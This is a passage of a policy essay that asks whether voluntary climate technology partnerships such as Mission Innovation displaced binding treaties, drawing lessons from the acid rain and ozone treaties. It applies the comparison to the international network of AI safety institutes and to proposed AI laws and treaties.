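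Whether the programme met its original goal depends on whether the goal was a cumulative total or a yearly rate. The goal was the equivalent of 50 million tonnes of carbon by 2015, or about 183 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The programme's cumulative total is now nearly four times that amount. But American officials usually described the programme's potential as a yearly rate, and even the 40 million tonnes of 2022 were little more than a fifth of the goal on that basis.

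The programme's cuts are also small compared with global methane emissions. The 31 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent saved in 2023 correspond to about 1.1 million tonnes of methane. Particle.news' *IEA Says Fossil-Fuel Methane Stayed Near Record Highs in 2025* (2026) reports that fossil fuels alone released about 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025, with no global decline. The 2023 savings equal less than 1% of that. They matter more in the short term than the usual conversion suggests, because methane traps about 83 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years. On that basis, they equal about 92 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

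Gas in a pipe is also much easier to measure than gas that escapes. Ozkul-Randles, Papa and Stowe (2026), in *The Landscape of International Cooperation for Methane Mitigation*, describe large gaps between official inventories and estimates from aircraft and satellites. A coal mine can therefore report an accurate figure for the methane it captures while its country has only a poor estimate of how much still leaks. Ozkul-Randles and colleagues count 44 international methane initiatives and conclude that the world needs better coordination among them more than it needs new ones.

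Methane to Markets became the Global Methane Initiative in 2010, when it had grown to 37 countries and added city wastewater to its work. In 2016 the members shifted their focus from developing projects to sharing good practice. In 2021 they extended the initiative's charter for ten years to match the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary promise by governments to cut the world's methane emissions by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030. The initiative now has 49 partner countries.

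The Global Methane Initiative's weak point was its dependence on the US government. EPA hosted the secretariat, but the initiative's *Steering Committee* page now describes that arrangement in the past tense and lists Canada as interim chair since July 2025. The last committee meeting listed there was in September 2024. EPA's *What the U.S. is Doing in the Global Methane Initiative* still credits the US government with a leading role, which looks out of date.

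### The Clean Energy Ministerial

The Obama administration launched the Clean Energy Ministerial in Washington on 19 and 20 July 2010, nine months before the Asia-Pacific Partnership closed. According to Yu, its 24 members produced about 75% of the world's greenhouse gases and made 90% of the world's clean energy investment. They included the Partnership's former members, the large European economies, Brazil and Russia, and smaller countries with strong clean energy policies, such as Denmark.

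Members choose which of its initiatives to join and have no duty to cut emissions. It resembles the Partnership in that respect, but it works mainly with governments, while the Partnership worked mainly with companies. Its appliance initiative, for example, encourages manufacturers to develop very efficient products and helps governments set minimum standards that keep the least efficient ones off the market. These standards bind manufacturers, even though the government has promised nothing to other countries.

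Much of the help is practical. By 2015, the Ministerial's Clean Energy Solutions Center had answered more than 160 requests for expert advice from nearly 80 countries. It helped Nicaragua design a framework for renewable energy and advised Mexico on appliance standards. Another initiative helped South Africa write electricity regulations and published a renewable energy roadmap for India. Officials from Canada, India and Mexico learned to use a free calculator for choosing street lights that can cut electricity use by up to half.

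These examples are more concrete than most of the Partnership's workshops, but they don't amount to a measured cut in emissions. At their first meeting, the members said their initiatives would avoid the need for more than 500 mid-sized power plants over 20 years. This claim is as hard to check as the Partnership's savings, because nobody knows how many plants countries would have built without the initiatives.

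Yu thinks the Ministerial lasted mainly because it helped the governments that ran it. An energy official drafting an efficiency standard has a reason to keep a body that will help, whereas the Partnership had mostly helped companies. The Ministerial also admitted environmental groups and international organisations, and gave awards to companies and governments that did well, so more people had a stake in it.

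The Ministerial was also less controversial, because Obama did not present it as an alternative to a UN agreement. In 2015 it described itself as "an important stop on the road" to the Paris talks. The members strengthened it that year with a steering committee and more initiatives. Yu adds that a body that avoids controversy by challenging nobody's ideas may have little political influence.

Yu's explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases and largely on what the two bodies published about themselves. The Partnership's situation in 2009 was also unusual, because a new American president already had plans for a broader forum that could take over its work. When Donald Trump, who rejected the Paris Agreement, took office in 2017, he had no such replacement, and the Ministerial continued. The Partnership and the methane programme depended on an American agency for basic administration,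 but the Ministerial no longer does, because its secretariat is now in Paris.

### Mission Innovation

World leaders announced Mission Innovation on 30 November 2015, the opening day of the Paris climate conference. Its members promised to "seek to double" their governments' spending on clean energy research, development and demonstration within five years. By 2020 its members were 23 countries and the European Union. The pledge covered only spending, but it included a numerical target and a deadline, both of which the Asia-Pacific Partnership had avoided.

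Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year. Mission Innovation said in its *Impact Report* (2019) that members were "on track". A few months earlier, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, had projected that they would get only halfway.

Both proved too optimistic. In the countries tracked by ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023), public spending rose 27%, or about 5% a year, from $21.1 billion in 2015 to $26.8 billion in 2020, after adjusting for inflation and price differences between countries. ITIF's headline figure is 16% because it averages the countries' percentage changes, giving Chile the same weight as the United States. Only the United Kingdom doubled its spending on time, and six countries cut theirs. The figures exclude China and India, which did not report data.

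Mission Innovation tells a happier story. It reports that members were spending $5.8 billion a year more by 2020, and names six countries that doubled their "MI related investments". ITIF's data for the same six look quite different:

| Country named as having doubled | Change in ITIF's data, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +113% |
| Canada | +56% |
| Netherlands | +54% |
| Japan | +15% |
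| Norway | −1% |
| Chile | −52% |

Both accounts can be true if they count different things. Mission Innovation measured each country's progress from a baseline that need not cover everything the government spends. Suppose a government spends 100 on clean energy research but counts only 20 towards the pledge. If it raises the 20 to 40 and keeps the rest unchanged, it doubles its baseline while its total spending rises by a fifth. ITIF also complains that Mission Innovation gives no sources for its figures, which makes the disagreement hard to settle. I would trust ITIF's numbers more, because they come mostly from a common International Energy Agency (IEA) database. ITIF had also campaigned for the doubling pledge, so it had no obvious reason to want the pledge to fail.

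A pledge can raise spending even if its target is missed. In *Energy Innovation Funding and Institutions in Major Economies*, Meckling, Galeazzi and colleagues (2022) found that cooperation in Mission Innovation was associated with a sudden jump in the growth of clean energy research budgets, while competition with China was associated with a slower, steadier rise. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published a summary, reports that energy research funding in seven large economies grew from $10.9 billion to $20.1 billion between 2001 and 2018, or less than 4% a year. The 5% annual growth during the pledge years looks slightly better, though the two figures cover different countries and kinds of energy. The pledge may have caused the jump, or governments that already planned to spend more may have been happy to sign.

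The American case suggests that pledges and budgets are only loosely linked. ITIF (2018) reported that the first Trump administration backed away from its predecessor's commitments under Mission Innovation. US research spending still rose by 36% between 2015 and 2020, faster than in most of the countries ITIF tracked, because Congress decides the research budget and presidents can only propose one.

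Members did not renew the doubling pledge. At the launch of a second phase on 31 May 2021, Mission Innovation (2021) promised a decade of innovation to speed up the Paris Agreement. Each member would describe its national innovation plans, attend the yearly ministerial meeting and join at least one major project. ITIF objected that this was a retreat, since a government could do all of it without spending more. Spain and France reached the old goal in 2021 and 2022, after the deadline.

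The second phase has still funded research. The Driving Urban Transitions Partnership (2026), a European funding programme that works with Mission Innovation, reports that joint calls have given more than €500 million to over 150 projects since 2019. The average of roughly €3 million a project is well above the Asia-Pacific Partnership's $1.1 million.

### Participation in 2025 and 2026

In October 2024, the American energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, joined the other ministers in Brazil for a combined meeting of the Clean Energy Ministerial and Mission Innovation, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Leading the Charge to Net-Zero through the Clean Energy Ministerial* (2024). In their *15th Clean Energy Ministerial and 9th Mission Innovation Ministerial Joint Ministerial Statement* (2024), the ministers welcomed the outcome of the UN's first global review of progress under the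 Paris Agreement.

A year after Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists among them the UN's scientific panel on climate change and the UN climate convention, which the United States had stayed in even under Bush.

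The Clean Energy Ministerial and Mission Innovation are still active, and South Korea hosted both in Busan in August 2025. The Ministerial's *Clean Energy Quarterly* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people from more than 25 member countries and partner organisations met in Brussels to prepare for a ministerial meeting in Riyadh in October 2026. Ethiopia, Spain and Uganda had just joined its initiative on cleaner heavy industry, bringing the membership to 15 countries. Germany and the IEA (2026) plan to host both bodies in Paris in 2027, and IEAGHG's *Energy Innovation Takes Centre Stage in Paris* (2026) mentions that Mission Innovation is aligning more closely with the IEA.

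The American role is less clear. Mission Innovation's *Steering Committee* page still lists an official from the US Energy Department, though this does not prove that anyone from the department attends the meetings. A speaker from a US government laboratory in Colorado recently took part in a Clean Energy Ministerial webinar on energy storage. This is some contact between experts, but far less involvement than sending a cabinet secretary.

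### Money, results and survival

The Asia-Pacific Partnership was unusual because it closed. The other partnerships lasted whether or not they achieved much, so survival is poor evidence of success. Members have few reasons to leave a partnership that costs little and requires little of them. The Asia-Pacific Partnership had those advantages too, but it lost its two political sponsors.

The partnership's lack of measured results was more typical. Only the methane programme counted emissions. Mission Innovation was the only one to set its members a spending target, and it dropped the target after most of them had missed it.

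Supporting a treaty made a partnership less divisive and less likely to displace binding commitments, but it did not make members keep their promises. The governments that launched Mission Innovation were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the same conference, so they are very unlikely to have meant the partnership as an excuse for staying out of the agreement. But the emission goals under Paris were not binding, so a partnership founded alongside it had fewer binding commitments to displace than one founded alongside the Kyoto Protocol.

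Whether a partnership served as an alternative to binding commitments depended largely on what its founders were doing about the treaty at the time, and not much on the partnership's design. Methane to Markets began as part of Bush's alternative approach and later supported a pledge that grew out of the UN talks' wider aims, but its work stayed much the same.

| Partnership | Alternative or supplement? | Money committed | Measurable result | Survival |
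|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Partnership (2005) | Officially a supplement to Kyoto; Australian ministers called it superior | About $200 million | No measured emission cuts | Closed in 2011 |
| Generation IV forum (2001) | Neither; nuclear research | Members fund their own research | Six reactor designs chosen | Still running after two decades |
| Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum (2003) | Part of Bush's technology approach | No common fund | Ten projects recognised by 2006 | Continued into the 2020s |
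| Hydrogen partnership (2003) | Part of Bush's technology approach | No common fund | Shared information; no emissions count | Active in 2026 |
| Methane to Markets, now the Global Methane Initiative (2004) | Part of Bush's approach, later a supplement | Up to $53 million planned by the US for the first five years | 689 million tonnes by 2024, including potential cuts | Charter extended in 2021; US no longer hosts it |
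| Clean Energy Ministerial (2010) | Supplement | Members support the initiatives they choose | Policies and standards; no emissions count | Active in 2026 |
| Mission Innovation (2015) | Supplement to Paris | Pledge to seek to double research spending | Spending up 27% in the countries ITIF tracked | Active in 2026, without the doubling pledge |

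## When has research cooperation led to binding limits?

Two environmental treaties best support the idea that a weak agreement can lead to binding limits. In 1979, European and North American governments promised to study air pollution that crosses borders, and in 1985 many of them accepted a binding cut in sulphur emissions. In March 1985, governments promised to study the ozone layer, and in September 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that damage it. Like the Partnership's Charter, the two original treaties had many provisions on research but set no limits.

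### A convention without numbers

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which makes rain acidic. In 1967 a Swedish scientist, Svante Odén, blamed Europe's growing emissions for the rising acidity of rain and lakes. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes the sceptical response from other rich countries, whose officials thought of sulphur dioxide as a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. Taller chimneys helped the people living nearby but sent the sulphur further away.

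Norway and Sweden wanted a treaty that would cut emissions, but the 1979 convention on long-range transboundary air pollution was weaker. Under it, members "shall endeavour to limit" pollution and reduce it "as far as possible" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, 1983). They also promised to do research, exchange information and meet at least once a year.

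Governments deliberately kept the convention weak. For its 25th anniversary, the United Nations published a history by people who had negotiated and run it. In it, the Dutch official Willem Kakebeeke recalls that the Nordic countries proposed specific cuts and most Western governments refused. Some of those governments also kept out any article on future protocols because they did not want the convention to grow. Another contributor, Lars Björkbom, thinks few governments had urgent environmental aims. In his view, East and West needed a harmless subject to cooperate on during the Cold War, and air pollution met that need.

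A critic writing in 1980 could reasonably have called this an empty institution.

### Whose sulphur fell where

The convention did take over one valuable project, a monitoring programme called EMEP that had started in 1977. Its stations measured sulphur in the air and rain, and governments reported how much sulphur their industries emitted. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow combined these reports with weather data to calculate where each country's sulphur came down.

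The result was a large table, which scientists on an earlier project had nicknamed a "blame matrix". It rests on a simple sum:

sulphur landing in a country = (share of country 1's emissions that lands there × country 1's emissions) + (the same for country 2) + …

These figures for 2000, in thousands of tonnes, come from the matrix in the UN history:

| Sulphur landing in | From Norway | From the UK | From Germany | From everywhere else, including the sea | Total |
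|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3.7 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 50.9 | 74.3 |
| United Kingdom | 0.0 | 131.0 | 2.0 | 58.7 | 191.7 |
| Germany | 0.1 | 24.9 | 162.0 | 159.2 | 346.2 |

Norway produced only 5% of the sulphur that fell on it. A 30% cut in British emissions would have reduced the sulphur falling on Norway by about 4,000 tonnes, more than Norway could have achieved by closing all its factories and power stations. Britain would have gained nothing measurable from a Norwegian cut.

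During the talks before the convention, British delegates doubted that acid rain crossed borders. According to Valentin Sokolovsky, a senior Soviet negotiator, EMEP's first results at the end of 1978 left them unable to defend that view. Sokolovsky had his own side's record to defend, but the matrix did make the British doubts hard to sustain. It also made it hard for any large emitter to claim that its share was too small to matter.

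### The 30% cut

Knowing who was responsible for the pollution did not by itself produce a limit. Western governments had had good evidence of long-range pollution since 1977, but most still refused to cut emissions. It took a change of mind by West Germany to bring about a limit. In 1980 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was endangering European forests, and German newspapers and magazines were soon full of reports about dying trees. The alarm was often exaggerated, and researchers had trouble showing that acid rain was the only cause, but by 1982 the German government wanted action.

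At the first meeting of the convention's Executive Body, in June 1983, Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that all members cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Canada and nine west European countries committed to that cut in Ottawa the following March. Germany then hosted a larger conference in Munich, where the Soviet bloc generally supported the proposal. In July 1985, 21 countries signed the sulphur protocol in Helsinki.

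Dieter Jost, a German delegate, recalls that a very simple calculation won officials over to the 30% cut in one afternoon and evening in Munich. Scrubbing equipment removed 80–95% of the sulphur in chimney gases, and fitting it to every large power station would lower most countries' emissions by about 30%. The figure did not come from the monitoring programme, EMEP, which had shown that emissions needed to fall at a time when nobody yet knew by how much.

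### What a forest can bear

The monitoring data mattered much more for the next protocol. In 1988 the Executive Body decided to base new negotiations on "critical loads", the amount of pollution that soil or water in a particular place can absorb without significant harm. Each country mapped its own critical loads. Researchers at IIASA, an international institute in Austria, then used a computer model to look for the cheapest set of cuts that would bring pollution closer to those levels.

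Suppose a forest receives 14 units of sulphur and can tolerate 8. Country A sends 30% of its emissions there and country B sends 10%. To remove the extra 6 units, A would have to cut its emissions by 20 units, or B by 60. If each unit cut costs A 5 and B 1, the total is 100 for A and 60 for B, so the larger cut in B is cheaper. This calculation requires the blame matrix, and no government would accept the result if a rival had drawn up the matrix alone.

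The 1994 protocol gave countries very different targets. Germany promised a cut of 87% and Greece one of 4%, according to Patt in *Transboundary Air Pollution*. Britain, which had refused the 30% protocol, signed this one and accepted a cut of 80% by 2010. Björkbom credits scientific and economic arguments for this, but adds that British resistance faded once the government had defeated the coal miners' union and could reorganise the energy industry.

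### Would the countries have cut anyway?

All 21 members of the 1985 protocol met its target of cutting sulphur emissions by 30% by 1993, and together they cut them by about half between 1980 and 1993. But the target was probably not very demanding, since *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad 1996) reports that all but five of the signatories had already reached it by 1989, four years early and only two years after the protocol took effect.

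Before the Soviet Union agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, it already planned to cut them by at least 43% in its European territory, because it was replacing coal and oil with natural gas. Björkbom says that many other countries met their obligations through nuclear and gas plants they had decided on long before the convention. Britain didn't sign the 30% agreement but still cut its emissions by 37%. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* reports that Sweden had already cut its emissions by more than 40% in a decade. It also found that governments responded in proportion to the damage they suffered at home.

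Economists have tried to separate the protocol's effect from these trends, with mixed results. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, cite a study by Ringquist and Kostadinova that found no significant effect once it accounted for countries choosing whether to join. Their own working paper estimated the effect at about 3% a year. But Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, lists the version they published in 2011 among the studies that found no effect.

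Isaksen compared each member with a weighted mixture of non-members whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty. With 1980 as the starting year, members' emissions were 23% below the comparison after five years and 22% below after ten. The difference is small and could be due to chance if the starting year is 1987, when the protocol took effect.

The whole gap had opened by about 1985, when governments were only just signing the protocol. Isaksen favours the explanation that countries expected the limit and acted early, which is plausible because the convention had been about sulphur from the beginning and the protocol measured cuts from 1980. But the figures are also consistent with countries cutting emissions anyway and then signing a treaty they could easily keep, as Isaksen acknowledges. The Nordic countries did not propose the 30% target until 1983, so the earliest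 cuts cannot have been made in anticipation of that particular number. The study also leaves out Germany, where the politics changed most, because reunification distorts its figures.

The convention also covers nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain too, and the same programme tracked them for the same governments. But the 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides only required members to return to their 1987 emissions by the end of 1994, and by 1993 their total had fallen by 4%. Murdoch and Sandler, in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, offer two reasons for the difference from sulphur. Sulphur comes mainly from power stations, which a government can easily regulate, while more than half of nitrogen oxides came from vehicles. More of a country's sulphur also falls on its own territory, so cutting it brings a larger benefit at home. Governments had good shared research on both pollutants, but they went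 much further where acting was easier and served their own interests.

North America's experience supports the same conclusion. The United States joined the 1979 convention but not the sulphur protocol. While Canada pressed for emission cuts, the United States began a ten-year research programme to confirm the science, and that research gave American officials a respectable reason to wait. Congress did not require large cuts until 1990, and the two countries signed an agreement on acid rain the next year.

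### The ozone layer

Countries discussed limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from the start of the Vienna Convention talks, although the convention looks like another case of research first and limits later. Manufacturers used these chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and, along with Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted others to do the same. The European Community, whose companies exported large quantities of CFCs, preferred a cap on production capacity that would have required little immediate change.

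Negotiators could not settle this before the Vienna conference in March 1985, so they adopted what they could agree on. Under UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), members would do research, share data and take suitable measures if they found that human activities were causing harm. The convention restricted no chemicals, but unlike the air pollution convention, it included provisions for adding protocols. In a separate resolution, the conference told a working group to continue drafting limits on CFCs and authorised another conference to adopt them, "if possible in 1987". Kakebeeke, who had watched governments keep such provisions out of the 1979 convention, was the conference's rapporteur.

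Less than two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. The ozone hole alarmed the public and made delay harder to defend. But researchers had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause when governments met in Montreal, and the negotiators relied mainly on forecasts of what would happen if CFC use kept growing.

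The US Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to act if it expected harm to the ozone layer, and after environmental campaigners sued, the agency had to decide in 1987 whether to propose new rules. American manufacturers therefore faced possible limits that would not apply to their European competitors. In 1986 their main lobby group announced its support for an international agreement.

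DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if there was a market. The prospect of limits revived the research, which then made the limits easier to accept. This counts against the view that governments should wait for technology before they regulate, since substitutes that cost more than CFCs had few buyers until governments restricted CFCs.

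Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrialised members would freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1998–99. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply. Members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that did not join. The threat of losing this trade gave importers a reason to join, an incentive that neither sulphur protocol provided.

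### How engineers helped to tighten the limits

The Montreal Protocol required members to review their limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from expert panels. The technology panel recruited many members from companies that used CFCs. Specialists in refrigeration, foam, solvents and other uses worked out which substitutes were available, what they cost and how soon each industry could switch. In electronics, for example, some manufacturers found they could clean circuit boards with other liquids or skip the cleaning.

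In 1989 the panel concluded that industry could almost eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. The next year, governments agreed to end their use in industrialised countries by that date, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, if that majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The new limits bound all members without further ratification.

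Like the Partnership's task forces, these panels brought together engineers from competing companies. No government had to act on the Partnership's steel handbook, but someone who told the ozone panel that a substitute worked helped set the date by which competitors had to adopt it. A company that had invested in the substitute therefore had good reason to come forward, and one that claimed it could not switch had to persuade specialists who knew the industry.

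### Stepping stone or substitute?

In both cases, governments that already wanted limits built the research arrangements or pushed for them. West Germany came to support limits because of forest damage, and American industry did so because of domestic law, not because research cooperation had won them over. But the arrangements still helped produce the limits. West Germany changed its policy in 1982 and had a binding treaty three years later, which would have been difficult without a body that already included both Eastern and Western Europe. The 1994 sulphur targets depended directly on shared data.

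These are also two of the most successful environmental treaties ever made, so they are a poor guide to how often research leads to limits. The carbon capture and hydrogen forums of 2003 have exchanged information for two decades without producing any. The successes are more useful for showing what the Partnership was missing:

| | European air pollution | Ozone layer | Asia-Pacific Partnership |
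|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation towards limits | From 1983, at the convention's own meetings | Under way before the convention, with a target date of 1987 | None |
| Measurement of each country's contribution | Emission reports, monitoring stations and a shared model | National figures on production and trade | None; members assessed their own progress |
| Leading governments | Nordic countries, then West Germany and Canada | United States, Canada and Nordic countries | United States and Australia, which were refusing binding targets |
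| Remedy | Scrubbers and a switch to gas | Substitutes within a few years | Efficiency measures, and carbon capture that was still experimental |

Whether research cooperation leads to binding limits seems to depend most on the leading governments. The 1979 convention had no mandate to negotiate limits, and its drafters had tried to keep it that way, but a few determined members proposed a limit at its first meeting. Measurement alone achieved less, as the weak protocol on nitrogen oxides shows.

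The Partnership can only partly be blamed for lacking the first two features, because the UN climate convention already had them. Carbon dioxide also spreads through the whole atmosphere, so the national inventories that industrialised countries file each year are enough to show who is responsible, without a blame matrix. When Australia and the United States elected leaders who did want limits, those leaders pursued them in the UN talks. The Partnership could still have helped those talks as the technology panel helped the Montreal Protocol, by telling negotiators how far each industry could cut emissions and by when. Japan offered some of its data for that purpose in 2008, but the members never assigned this work to the task forces.

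## Is AI safety cooperation taking the place of binding commitments?

AI safety institutes have expertise like that of the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, but no treaty limits the development of advanced AI, so the institutes have no negotiators to advise. Their cooperation might help bring about such a treaty, as shared monitoring of sulphur did in Europe. It might also persuade governments and voters that someone is already dealing with the problem.

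### What the Network does

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, lists the current members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

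At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations promised a little over $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. That is about a twentieth of what seven governments committed to the Asia-Pacific Partnership. Some national institutes have far more money. Britain, for example, put £100 million into the task force that became its institute.

Members test AI models together, partly to find out whether they get the same results. In the first exercise, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, command of several languages and a tendency to invent answers. By July 2025 the members had moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The British and American institutes have also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the companies' cooperation.

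In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would coordinate it. MLex reported the change under the title *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests of language models. They plan to work next on how to test agents.

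The Network cannot license developers, inspect their premises or order them to stop, and neither can most of its members' institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The European Union is an exception, because the office that represents it in the Network also enforces the EU's AI Act.

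The American arrangement is harder to classify. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets national security agencies examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the review is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. But Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. The government can evidently hold back a model, though it did so through trade law rather than its safety institute.

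### Demands for an international limit

Critics accused the climate partnerships of displacing a treaty. With AI, people are asking for two kinds of binding commitment, an agreement between countries and laws within them. A government can want one and reject the other, so the evidence for each should be assessed separately.

One plan would turn the institutes into enforcers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would apply to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. It would work in four steps:

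1. The institutes choose the threshold and revise it as technology improves.
2. They or other public bodies test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
3. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, governments must make sure that development pauses.
4. Governments check compliance by tracking chips, monitoring data centres and requiring cloud companies to report how much computation their customers use.

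Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. It is conditional because developers could continue as long as the institutes were satisfied.

One binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Governments that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the treaty leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and each government decides how to apply it to private companies, so a country could comply while one of its companies trained a model that nobody knew how to control.

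On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for something more ambitious in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems that do much of the work of building better ones. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking governments to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. The request is therefore closer to the research conventions of 1979 and 1985 than to the limits that followed them.

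The United States and China have begun bilateral talks on AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement in Shenzhen on 19 November but gives no details of the guardrails. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks a real agreement on pace will be difficult because China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

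None of this diplomacy went through the Network, which could hardly host it without China.

### Demands for domestic law

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for both cooperation and binding law. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and that democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would restrict how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

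Members of the US Congress have made more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
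| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three is law. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican formally supports it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as backers of the original FRONTIER Act in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

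Demand for binding rules has grown while the Network has been operating. This counts against the idea that the Network has satisfied that demand, though demand might have grown faster without it. The domestic proposals are much further along than the international ones. Congress has draft clauses to debate, whereas the treaty is a researchers' plan that no major government has taken up.

### Which came first, the opposition or the institutes?

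The Partnership's two leading members had rejected Kyoto years before they founded it. The Network's founders had a more mixed record, and two of them, the United States and the European Union, were not setting it up to avoid binding rules altogether. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and he created the American institute as part of the same policy. The European Union's governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day as the Seoul statement.

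Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, more than five months before the Seoul summit, and cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Network therefore did not cause his opposition. American reluctance to accept international control of powerful technologies is much older than the institutes, as the Senate's vote on Kyoto shows.

Britain's case is less straightforward. On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government would not "rush to regulate" AI. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said Britain would instead build the capacity to test AI models within government. He announced the institute in the same speech, which is the clearest example of a leader offering an AI safety institute before, or in place of, a law.

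Sunak's argument may well have been sincere. A law written in 2023 could have targeted the wrong risks, and a government that knows little about AI has good reason to hire people who know more. But the same argument could justify delay indefinitely, because there will always be a newer model that officials do not yet understand. Sunak set no date for legislating and did not say how much Britain would need to know first.

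Even with the institute in place, the Labour party, then in opposition, promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Labour won that July, but in February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. By November 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe, the institute still depended on the companies' goodwill.

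Britain comes closest to a case of displacement among the Network's members, for much the same reasons as Japan did among the Partnership's. The British government had a real choice, had leaned towards a binding rule, and already had a voluntary arrangement that worked quite well. But it reportedly delayed the bill because of American opposition, which would have existed without the institute. The case would be stronger if cabinet papers showed ministers arguing that they could drop the bill because companies were already letting AISI test their models.

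### What governments said at the summits

Governments have held AI summits since 2023, and the emphasis has moved away from safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift towards sovereignty, investment and the spread of AI. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, although it was not binding and China signed it. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

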